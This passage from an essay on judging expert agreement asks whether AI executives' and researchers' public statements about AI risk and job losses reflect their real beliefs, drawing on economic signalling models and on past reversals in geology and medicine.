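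- **Social calibration:** the experts mean the same thing by their main terms and accept the same standards of evidence.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** several different kinds of evidence seem to agree, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

Independent biases can lead different groups to the same conclusion, so their agreement isn't enough to show that the evidence supports it. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most doctors wrongly believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Miller attributes the mistake to a combination of a prominent scientist's 1954 paper, a theory that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach, and drug companies that profited from long-term treatment. Varied evidence isn't enough either if it all has one sponsor. Miller imagines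 several kinds of study, all funded by tobacco companies, that find passive smoking harmless.

Miller doesn't require unanimity. If each of 100 experts has a 95 percent chance of accepting a claim, they will almost never all accept it, but more than 90 usually will. LeCun's dissent alone therefore doesn't show that AI researchers lack a consensus, though it matters whether they have dealt with his reasons.

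Some claims about AI meet the conditions better than others. The claim that AI's abilities have grown quickly meets all three conditions well. Researchers use shared tests, and the evidence includes scored forecasts, mathematical results, company revenue and METR's measurements of software tasks. People who disagree strongly about AI's danger can accept that evidence, as can people with no stake in an AI company.

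The claim that extinction from AI deserves serious attention does less well. On calibration, it resembles Miller's example of a 1994 United Nations agreement on population, which countries could all support because they interpreted terms such as "reproductive rights" differently. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent can sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, and so can someone who puts it at 50 percent. Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence, and the UCL team objects to asking for probabilities at all.

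The evidence for that claim is varied but indirect. Theoretical arguments and the security incidents of 2026 both suggest that people can lose control of AI agents, at least temporarily. Neither shows how often such a failure would become a catastrophe that humanity couldn't stop. AI companies control much of the evidence about the most capable models, so findings that seem independent may depend on what a few firms choose to disclose.

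The claim's strongest support is the range of people who are concerned. They work at different universities and companies and in different countries, and the 2023 AI Impacts survey found concern even among researchers who had thought little about the subject. One company's interests or one circle of friends therefore can't easily explain all the concern, although those researchers may be repeating what they have heard.

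There is no consensus that AI will *probably* cause extinction, so Miller's conditions don't apply to that claim. The people who hold it are mostly safety specialists, many of whom learned the arguments from the same small group of writers. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts would be, and an outsider has to judge the claim mainly on the arguments and evidence for it.

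## Recognising strategic repositioning

Experts who imitate their colleagues believe what they say, but those who reposition strategically may not. When they don't, counting independent opinions doesn't help, because an outsider can count only the opinions experts state, not the ones they hold. The outsider has to ask instead what an expert stood to gain from a statement, and whether someone who believed the opposite would have said the same thing.

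### When talk is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, but that it gets vaguer as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100, and a government wants its response to match the danger. An expert knows the true level but wants a response 10 points stronger than that level warrants. If the government believed the expert's figure, the expert would overstate the danger by 10. The government would expect this and subtract 10, so the expert would add more, and soon the government couldn't infer the true level from an exact figure.

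The expert can still credibly say whether the danger is "low" (below 30) or "high" (above 30). The government responds with the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. If the danger is exactly 30, the expert wants a response of 40, halfway between the two, so either message is equally good. Below 30 the expert prefers a response of 15, and above 30 a response of 65, so the expert has no reason to lie. For a bias of b points, the dividing line is at 50 − 2b. At a bias of 25, the line reaches zero and the government learns nothing. A bias of 5 allows up to three different messages, and a bias of 1 allows up to seven.

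In this example, the expert's answer of "low" is more informative than "high" because it narrows the danger to a range of 30 points rather than 70. If a company wants a weaker response than the danger warrants, its warnings are more informative than its reassurances. But the listener has to know which way the speaker is biased, and with AI companies that is often unclear.

### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that would be too great a sacrifice for someone who didn't believe what it expressed. Michael Spence used this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers can learn about applicants' ability from their degrees because less able people find degrees harder to get.

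A sacrifice alone doesn't show that an expert is sincere. Suppose being believed is worth 10 units to an expert. If a sincere expert would lose 6 units by doing something and an insincere one would lose 15, only the sincere expert will do it. If both would lose 6, both will do it, and the audience can't tell from the sacrifice who is sincere.

Resigning from an AI company to give a warning comes fairly close to meeting Spence's condition. Someone who thinks the company's products may cause a disaster has less to lose by leaving than a colleague who looks forward to a long career there. But a famous researcher who leaves may gain an audience, a book contract or money for a new institute, and so can lose little overall.

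Precise forecasts can also be evidence that an expert is sincere if people keep records, because an expert who makes one without believing it will probably look foolish later. A warning that AI "could pose serious risks" doesn't provide this evidence, since nothing that happens could prove it wrong.

### Why "against interest" is hard to apply

American courts sometimes admit a secondhand statement because it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. Outsiders often judge experts by the same rule, and trust a company more when it criticizes its own product. The rule works badly for AI because most statements a company makes about AI can both hurt and help the company.

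| What a company says | How it could hurt the company | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| **AI could cause a catastrophe** | Invites strict rules and frightens customers | Makes the product sound powerful and the company responsible |
| **AI will replace many jobs** | Angers voters, who may oppose data centers or demand taxes | Tells investors how much paid work the product could take over |
| **AI will replace few jobs** | Suggests a smaller market | Reassures workers and officials |
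| **Governments should license AI** | Delays its own products | Delays smaller rivals more |

Anthropic has a commercial reason to talk about the dangers of AI. Hagey reports in *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* that Amodei, in communication with colleagues, has likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. People inside Anthropic say its brand strategy is to present the company as the "healthy alternative". A company with that strategy benefits when the public thinks that AI is dangerous but that some developers are safer than others, though Amodei may still believe everything he says about the danger.

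Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 is just as hard to interpret. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risks took up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. The law requires companies to disclose such risks, and investors can sue over omissions, so warning of them just before selling shares was not clearly against the company's interest. The founders also presented Anthropic as a company created largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, so the warnings supported the sales pitch. Still, they count against the simplest strategic theory, that a company will play down danger before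 a share sale.

### The charge of hype and regulatory capture

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. That month Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect their position, a practice economists call regulatory capture. Other critics made the simpler charge of hype, since warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful.

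Licensing could protect large firms from smaller competitors. If a license cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with billions in revenue could easily pay, but a startup with $5 million couldn't. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe the politics of such rules. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were closed. In Yandle's account the Baptists are sincere, so finding a bootlegger in the coalition doesn't show that the moral argument is wrong.

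Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which doesn't fit the idea of a corporate plot. Bengio and many other signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement were academics with no product to protect. In 2016, long before OpenAI released a chatbot, AI Impacts found a median estimate of a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. So the companies didn't invent the fear. They may still have used it, and an executive who sincerely feared a catastrophe could also have preferred rules that were easy for a large company to follow.

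The critics had their own interests. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away, and Ng ran AI businesses and an investment fund. But as early as 2015, Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so he didn't adopt his view to suit the politics of 2023.

It helps to look at whom a company's proposed rules would burden. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that outside evaluators test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and that the government be able to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. These rules would bind Anthropic immediately and exempt small developers, which doesn't look much like regulatory capture. But they would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a large rival that does less testing. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that some in Silicon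 Valley suspect he wants to slow AI and "shut out the competition".

### Sam Altman on licensing

Altman moved in the opposite direction. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead in the technology. He still accepted that there should be some rules.

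Some of what happened in between was real evidence about the drawbacks of licensing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's, which made it more plausible that delays at home would help a foreign competitor. But executives' incentives also changed that month. President Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, so a chief executive who asked for licensing would have been asking an administration that didn't want it.

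OpenAI's conduct suggests that it was never as committed to strict rules as the 2023 testimony implied. In June 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 to keep its general-purpose models out of the "high risk" category in the European Union's AI Act. His report drew on documents that the European Commission had released. Someone who had read them would have been less surprised by the 2025 testimony, so repositioning is probably part of the explanation.

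When someone turns against licensing, whatever the reason, an outsider learns very little about the danger of AI. A person can oppose the policy because it seems too slow or too costly while being just as worried as before.

### The retreat on jobs in May 2026

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He urged companies and governments to stop "sugar-coating" the prospect.

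Amodei sounded milder on May 5, 2026, at an Anthropic press event on financial services, where he shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made coal power cheaper. But Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "big disruption".

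Three weeks later, Altman spoke by video link to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event in Sydney. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now" and was delighted to have been wrong. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that he also defended having raised the risk, adding that "it still may" happen. In Commonwealth Bank's own report, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), he warns against the "psychologically convenient" belief that the changes are far away. Altman therefore withdrew a forecast about the speed of change more than one about where AI will eventually lead.

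His earlier view was also milder than some headlines implied. He said on a podcast in 2025, as Rogelberg notes, that many jobs would go away but that people had always been good at finding new things to do.

#### The case for a strategic change

Both men had reasons to sound calmer. The week before, Reuters had reported that OpenAI would soon file confidentially for a share offering, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. Lichtenberg mentions Anthropic's lawsuit with the Pentagon and its difficult relations with regulators. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half of Americans feared AI would put someone in their household out of work, and an NBC poll in which only 26 percent viewed AI positively. Local campaigns had also started to block data centers.

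Executives at Microsoft and Nvidia also softened their language. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said early in 2026 that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, and later explained that "tasks" did not mean jobs. Both companies went public decades ago, so an upcoming IPO can't explain the change. Public hostility or the labor data could explain it.

The stated reasons only weakly suggest that new evidence changed their views. Altman gave no employment figures. His main example was that he had let an AI answer his messages, then went back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with people. Both men were also speaking to bankers, who might buy AI systems but wouldn't want their staff to panic.

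#### The case for updating

The labor market had in fact held up better than Altman expected. Besides the Yale Budget Lab's finding of no significant change in highly exposed jobs, Axios cited Stanford researchers who found that unemployment had risen mostly in the sectors least exposed to AI. Openings for software engineers on Indeed were up more than 18 percent in a year, while openings overall were down 4.3 percent. A month before Altman spoke, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, had concluded that early evidence didn't show a simple pattern of displacement.

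Some figures pointed the other way. Technology companies had cut more than 115,000 jobs by May, close to the 124,000 they cut in all of 2025, and several blamed AI. Blaming AI may also be strategic. A former Microsoft executive told Axios that AI was becoming a convenient excuse for any layoff.

The mild data should have changed the two men's forecasts by different amounts. Altman said he had expected visible losses by 2026, so their absence directly contradicted his forecast. Amodei had allowed up to five years. Suppose he gave a 50 percent chance of a severe shock in that time, equally likely to begin in any of the five years. The chance of a quiet first year would have been 80 percent if the shock was coming and 100 percent if it wasn't. His estimate should then fall from 50 percent to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44 percent. It should fall further if he had expected early signs, such as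 rising unemployment in exposed jobs, but one quiet year couldn't justify abandoning the warning.

#### What happened afterwards

Amodei didn't abandon it. Five weeks after the May event, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), released with the essay, repeated the point. Anthropic's prospectus was more than four months away. If he had softened his words in May to help the share sale, he would probably have kept them soft until the sale was over. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported his warning about entry-level jobs after Anthropic had gone public, but he had adopted the stronger tone months earlier.

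Altman held his view for longer, and kept it after his incentives changed. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that by September he was calling a stock-market listing "ill-advised". If the listing had been his main reason for sounding calm, he had less need to do so that autumn. Yet *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z* (Fore, 2026) reports that in October he told Stanford business students that AI would take over "wide swaths" of current jobs, but more slowly than many people expect. That is close to what he said in Sydney. He still had other reasons to reassure people, though, because public hostility hadn't gone away.

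So the joint retreat was smaller than it first appeared. Altman probably changed his view on timing, and said so at a convenient moment and in a flattering way. Amodei changed his emphasis for one audience and then changed it back, which fits repositioning better than a change of belief, though the share offering doesn't explain it well.

### How public opinion can flip while private opinion hardly moves

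People throughout a community can also hide their private views. Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. In his model, each person weighs the discomfort of hiding what they think against the penalty for saying it, and the penalty shrinks as more people speak out. A person's threshold is the number of others who must speak out before that person will.

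Suppose ten researchers privately worry about AI to different degrees, on a scale from 0 to 100. The penalty for saying so is 100 if nobody else has spoken, and falls by 10 for each colleague who has. Each researcher speaks once the penalty is no greater than their own worry.

| | Private worry of the ten researchers | Average | Number who speak out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday** | 100, 80, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 0 | 53 | 1 |
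| **Tuesday** | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 0 | 54 | 9 |

On Monday the most worried researcher speaks. The penalty for the next person is then 90, higher than anyone else's worry, so the others stay silent. On Tuesday one researcher's worry has risen from 80 to 90, so that researcher speaks too. The penalty falls to 80, the third researcher speaks, and this continues until only the person with no worry is silent. An outsider would see the share of the group voicing alarm jump from 10 to 90 percent, although average private worry had risen by one point.

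Experts can reverse their public position without changing their private views. If an open letter made the subject more respectable and cut the penalty by a fifth at every stage, the same nine researchers would speak out even if they were no more worried than on Monday. Their views could be years old and rest on careful work, so a sudden public reversal doesn't show that they panicked or followed a fashion, or that anything new came to light that week.

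The events of 2023 partly fit this model. Many researchers first expressed alarm publicly that spring, but confidential surveys had found concern much earlier. In the 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, months before ChatGPT, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Amodei told Big Technology that as powerful systems came closer he had "wanted to say those things more forcefully, more publicly", which describes a change in what he was willing to say. Hinton and Bengio, however, both described a change in their beliefs.

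Kuran's model also allows for people to exaggerate their concern. When most colleagues are alarmed, the penalty may fall on anyone who is still calm. The researcher whose worry is 20 now belongs to an alarmed majority and may use stronger language than that worry supports. Public statements can therefore understate private concern before the majority view flips and overstate it afterwards.

### Checking public statements against other evidence

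Five kinds of evidence can help show whether experts believe what they say: their anonymous answers, internal documents, what they gave up, what they did, and whether people with opposite interests changed their views in the same direction.

Researchers can measure the effect of anonymity by telling a random half of a survey's respondents that their names will appear beside their answers. If the named half reports less concern, some of them are probably hiding it. When experts don't trust promises of anonymity, a list experiment can protect them. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.8, about 40 percent agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own answer. Both methods measure groups, so they can't show what one chief executive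 thinks. Journalists' reports of private fear inside AI companies are weaker evidence than a survey, because the people who talk to reporters choose to do so.

Internal documents can reveal individual views, especially if people wrote them before they had a reason to perform for an audience. *Amodei Video Games for AI Job Losses* (Thakker, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal story in which Amodei, while still at OpenAI, reportedly suggested immersive video games for people left jobless by AI. The summary separates what the newspaper reported from what remains unconfirmed. If the report is right, his concern about jobs predates Anthropic and can't have begun as advertising for it. But internal messages can be strategic too, since executives know colleagues may leak them or a court may order their release.

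The check closest to Spence's costly signal is whether the person gave up money or a position. Hinton gave up his post at Google, and Jacob Coxon forfeited equity when he left Anthropic. Altman and Amodei gave up nothing comparable in May 2026. Altman may have lost some credibility as a forecaster by admitting error, but he could present the admission as good news.

Readers can also check whether conduct changed along with the words. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in June the company proposed taxing AI companies, itself included, to help workers who lose their jobs. The proposal costs Anthropic little until a legislature passes it, and rivals would have to pay the tax as well. The company's hiring is more informative. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* reports that its executives don't plan to expand much beyond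 the present staff of over 3,000, because they don't want to lay people off when Claude can do more of the work. A fast-growing company that turns down useful employees for this reason is accepting a loss to act on its forecast, though it may also simply be saving on salaries.

Agreement between people with opposite interests is valuable evidence because the same motive can't explain both their views. *A Model of Expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two experts and shows that consulting a second expert always helps if the two have opposite biases, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Altman, Suleyman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, all benefit when the public feels less threatened by AI, so on this reasoning their three reassurances provide little more evidence than one would.

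Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is a more useful witness. In July 2026 he wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market and didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*). This contradicted his chief executive's repeated warnings. He also reported that hiring of young workers had softened in the jobs most exposed to AI, which didn't support this milder view. But Anthropic still gains if the public is less afraid for its jobs, so the milder view doesn't go against his employer's interests. Labor unions gain from showing that AI harms workers, so the milder view would be considerably stronger if their own figures supported it.

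## Reversals in other sciences whose outcome is known

Nobody knows yet which experts are right about the danger of AI, so an outsider can't test the signs described so far on the AI debate. Older disputes in other sciences are more suitable, because later evidence has settled most of them.

### Plate tectonics

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to coastlines, fossils and rocks that matched on opposite sides of the Atlantic, but he couldn't explain what force would move a continent. Most geologists rejected the idea for the next fifty years. American geologists were the most hostile, according to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, partly because few of them worked on the Southern Hemisphere, where the theory explained the most.

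Some of the first new evidence came from magnetism. Many rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic pole at the time they form. If the continents had never moved, North American and European rocks of the same age should indicate the same pole. They consistently indicated different poles, but the difference disappeared if the two continents had once been joined. This evidence converted Keith Runcorn, a British geophysicist, to continental drift in the 1950s, but few others followed. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* cites historians who think that most geologists knew too little about rock magnetism to judge the result, and that disagreement among the specialists encouraged everyone else to wait.

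In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews made a prediction that could easily have failed. If molten rock rises at mid-ocean ridges, hardens and spreads out on both sides, the new sea floor should record each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field, leaving matching magnetic stripes on the two sides of a ridge. In 1966 researchers published measurements from the South Pacific that matched almost perfectly. In April 1967 some geologists found the evidence "formidable" and others were not yet convinced, according to a report reprinted in Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*. Drilling in the South Atlantic then showed that the sea floor gets older with distance from the ridge, as the theory required. By 1971 an introductory textbook described continental drift as widely accepted.

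After half a century of dispute, most of the change took about five years. The people who could interpret the new measurements changed their minds first, and the majority followed after a prediction came true. In 1978 Matthew Nitecki and colleagues published *Acceptance of Plate Tectonic Theory by Geologists*, a survey of when and why geologists had accepted the theory. Researchers can rarely question the participants in a completed reversal. But the answers depend on memory, and a geologist who had held out until 1970 might prefer to remember accepting the theory earlier. Many geologists who couldn't read a magnetic profile must have taken the specialists' word for it, so even this reversal included some imitation.

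### Stomach ulcers

A large study supported Miller's example of a mistaken consensus, doctors' belief that acid causes ulcers. In 1954 an American researcher reported finding no bacteria in 1,180 stomach samples, and *Helicobacter pylori Infection* says that enthusiasm for looking for them then declined. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in samples from inflamed stomachs. He and Barry Marshall, a junior doctor, then found them in most of the ulcer patients they examined. In 1984 they proposed that the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) and contributes to ulcers.

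Stomach specialists were very skeptical, for some good reasons. The bacteria might have moved into stomachs that were already damaged, and many people carry them without ever developing an ulcer. Marshall and another researcher, Arthur Morris, each drank a culture of the bacteria to test the first possibility. *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders* (Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan, 2013) reports that this produced gastritis and that the bacteria could then be recovered from the stomach. The experiment showed that the bacteria can inflame a healthy stomach, but it did not show that they cause ulcers.

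Trials of antibiotics came closer to settling the question. If bacteria cause ulcers, killing them should stop ulcers from coming back. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, ulcers returned within a year in 86 percent of patients given an acid-reducing drug and a placebo, but in 8 percent of those given the same drug with antibiotics. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacterium. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

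The reversal took about ten years and began with two people who had little standing among stomach specialists. It also went against commercial interests, because a patient cured by antibiotics no longer needs to buy acid-reducing drugs for years. Repositioning is therefore a poor explanation for it.

### A five-sentence letter about opioids

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients. They reported that 11,882 had received at least one opioid, and that only four patients with no history of addiction developed a well-documented addiction, or about one in 3,000. But the patients were in hospital, most of them briefly, so the figure is very weak evidence about the risk of addiction for people who take opioids at home for months or years to treat chronic pain.

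Many doctors had avoided prescribing opioids for chronic pain because they feared addiction. From the 1980s, pain specialists argued that this fear was exaggerated, and some of them cited the letter. In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), Pamela Leung, David Juurlink and colleagues found 608 citations of it. According to Inverse, 439 of these, or 72 percent, used the letter to support claims that opioids were safe, and citations rose sharply after the long-acting opioid OxyContin arrived in the mid-1990s. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports that most of the citations didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital.

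The claim also became stronger as it spread. The Cullman Times' *How the opioid crisis traces back to a five-sentence scholarly letter* (2017) quotes a 1998 article that described patients in pain with no history of drug abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". The new view was badly wrong. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 183,000 Americans died from overdoses involving prescription opioids. Leung and colleagues think the careless citations contributed to the crisis, and Jick has said he regrets how people used the letter.

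An outsider in 1998 could have noticed that the one fact the letter had contributed was 18 years old and concerned a different group of patients. The seller of OxyContin also had a great deal to gain, and in 2007 an affiliate of the drug's maker, Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about its risk of addiction. As with tetracycline, advertising and imitation among doctors happened at the same time, so the citation counts can't show how much each contributed.

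### Following citations back to the data

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg developed a systematic way to find claims like this one. A researcher chooses one specific claim, collects every paper that addresses it, and records which papers contain relevant data and which cite one another. The researcher can then follow each chain of citations to see whether it ends in data that support the claim.

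Greenberg's example was the claim that a protein called beta amyloid damages the muscles of people with a rare disease. Six early papers contained data that weakened or contradicted it, but they received only about 6 percent of the citations to the early data. He described three ways in which a claim can gain authority that it hasn't earned:

- **Citation bias:** authors cite the studies that support the claim and ignore those that don't.
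- **Amplification:** papers with no new data repeat the claim, so that it seems to have far more support than it does.
- **Invention:** authors turn a hypothesis into a fact, or attribute a finding to a paper that doesn't contain it.

None of this requires dishonesty. Someone who copies a reference from a colleague's paper without reading it can take part in all three.

Researchers have since used the method on other subjects. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 papers about operations to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Surgeons who believed in the operation cited one another heavily, while an article that questioned whether it worked received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces standard figures for how much food irrigation produces and how much water it uses. The network for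 the water figures alone included 2,926 documents. The paper calculates how many citation chains ended in a document that didn't make the claim or made it without citing a source.

Researchers can also start with the evidence. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* lists the randomized trials of fat-controlled diets for heart patients and records which reviews cited each one. This shows which trials a reviewer left out.

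These methods show only how a belief spread, so a claim with poor citations may still be true. An outsider can use them on a small scale by tracing a claim's citations by hand. For example, anyone who traces the claim that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction will probably arrive at the AI Impacts surveys. The figure does come from real data, but the data are opinions, and one of the questions behind it was about "extremely bad" outcomes, a wider category than extinction.

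### Hormone therapy, reversed twice

Before 2002 doctors often prescribed estrogen, usually with a second hormone called progestin, to women who had reached menopause. *Overview of Aging, Skin Health, Estrogen, Menopause and HRT* notes that they prescribed it to treat symptoms such as hot flashes and to prevent heart disease, weak bones and mental decline, sometimes in women with no significant symptoms. Much of the evidence came from observational studies, in which women who had chosen to take hormones had less heart disease, but these women may have been healthier to begin with.

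In 1998 a randomized trial called HERS found that hormones didn't prevent heart attacks in women who already had heart disease. A study of one California county, *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates*, found that use of the combined treatment fell by only 14 percent over the next three years.

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a much larger randomized trial, had begun in 1993. In July 2002 its investigators stopped the combined treatment early, after an average of 5.2 years. For every 10,000 women who took it for a year, there were about eight more cases of invasive breast cancer, eight more strokes, seven more heart attacks or deaths from heart disease, and five fewer hip fractures than with a placebo. This time doctors and patients reacted almost at once. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement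 therapy usage* cites a 66 percent drop in prescriptions for the leading combined pill. American prescriptions for all hormone therapy fell from 26.5 million in 2001 to 16.9 million in 2003.

This reversal rested on good evidence, but many people applied the result more widely than the trial justified. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* points out that the average participant was 63 and that most had gone through menopause more than ten years earlier. The trial had also tested only one kind of estrogen pill, alone or with one kind of progestin. But in January 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began adding warnings to the whole class of drugs, including patches and vaginal creams that the WHI hadn't studied. Many women in their early fifties with severe symptoms gave up treatment.

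#### The reappraisal

Later analyses of the WHI data suggested that women who start hormones soon after menopause may face lower risks. This led to the "timing hypothesis", that hormones protect the heart if women start early enough. In Britain, prescribing fell between 2000 and 2005 and began to rise quickly in 2015. *Hormone replacement therapy prescribing in menopausal women in the UK* suggests that the rise was due to new national guidelines, the reanalyses, and campaigns to raise awareness of menopause.

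In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the most prominent warnings from more than 20 products. Medical Economics (2025) reported that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed the earlier fear on "medical groupthink" and said that up to 50 million women had missed out on a treatment that might have helped them. The FDA approved the first six new labels in February 2026. According to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026), it had approved nine by the end of October, and warnings about breast cancer and heart disease remained in less prominent parts of the label.

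WHI took no position on the warnings but noted that no similarly large randomized trial since 2002 had changed the balance of risks and benefits for hormone pills. Its trials had included 8,833 women in their fifties, and the combined pill raised the risk of breast cancer at every age. Jacques Rossouw, a WHI investigator, objected in a personal commentary that the FDA was failing to give women reliable information. He wrote that the timing hypothesis "remains but a hypothesis" because the trial needed to test it isn't feasible. Former members of the trial's safety board also objected and called for an open advisory panel, which the FDA hadn't convened.

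The FDA's decision looks more like repositioning than updating, because it followed a change in the agency's leadership and no new trial of comparable size had appeared. But the milder view of hormones doesn't depend on the FDA. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists also stressed their value in new guidance in October 2026. JoAnn Manson, a Harvard professor who helped run the WHI, told ABC News (*There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes*, 2026) that hormones should be the first treatment for moderate to severe symptoms, though not for every woman.

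Much of the apparent conflict comes from confusing two uses of hormones, preventing chronic disease and relieving symptoms. The 2002 result on prevention still stands, and WHI investigators have long accepted that it is reasonable for women to take hormones to relieve symptoms. Their advice does differ from the FDA's on how long treatment should last. RAPS, an association for people who work in drug regulation, reports that the FDA recommended deleting the advice to use the lowest effective dose for the shortest time, which WHI investigators still give.

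### The global cooling consensus that never existed

People who doubt warnings about climate change often say that scientists in the 1970s predicted an ice age and then reversed themselves. Magazines did run stories about cooling in that decade, and a few scientists took the possibility seriously. Temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere had fallen slightly since the 1940s, and researchers knew that air pollution can block sunlight.

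Fleck and Connolley explained that the argument over whether climate scientists in the 1970s had agreed on global cooling had consisted of "competing anecdotes", with each side quoting whichever old articles it preferred. So Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, counted papers in scientific journals from 1965 to 1979. They found seven that supported cooling, 44 that predicted warming and 20 that were neutral, so only about one in ten supported the supposed consensus. Science News' *Cooling climate ‘consensus’ of 1970s never was* quotes Richard Somerville, a climatologist who wasn't among the authors, as saying that talk of cooling was common in the media but not in scientific journals.

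A count of papers gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one, and it depends on how the authors classified each. All three were also tired of hearing the myth, so they had a side in the argument. But a few misclassified papers wouldn't be enough to make the seven a majority.

Anyone who tried to explain why climate scientists had changed their minds would therefore have been explaining a change that didn't happen. The same could happen with AI. Magazine writers looking back in 2030 at the headlines of May 2026 may conclude that experts had stopped expecting AI to affect jobs, although the two executives behind those headlines had made a more limited claim.

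### How often established medical practice fails a test

*A Decade of Reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, estimates how often experts in medicine turn out to be wrong, which individual cases can't show. They read every original article the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested a practice doctors already used.

| Result of the test | Articles | Share |
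|---|---|---|
| **The practice was no better than what it had replaced, or was worse** | 146 | 40% |
| **The practice worked** | 138 | 38% |
| **Inconclusive** | 79 | 22% |

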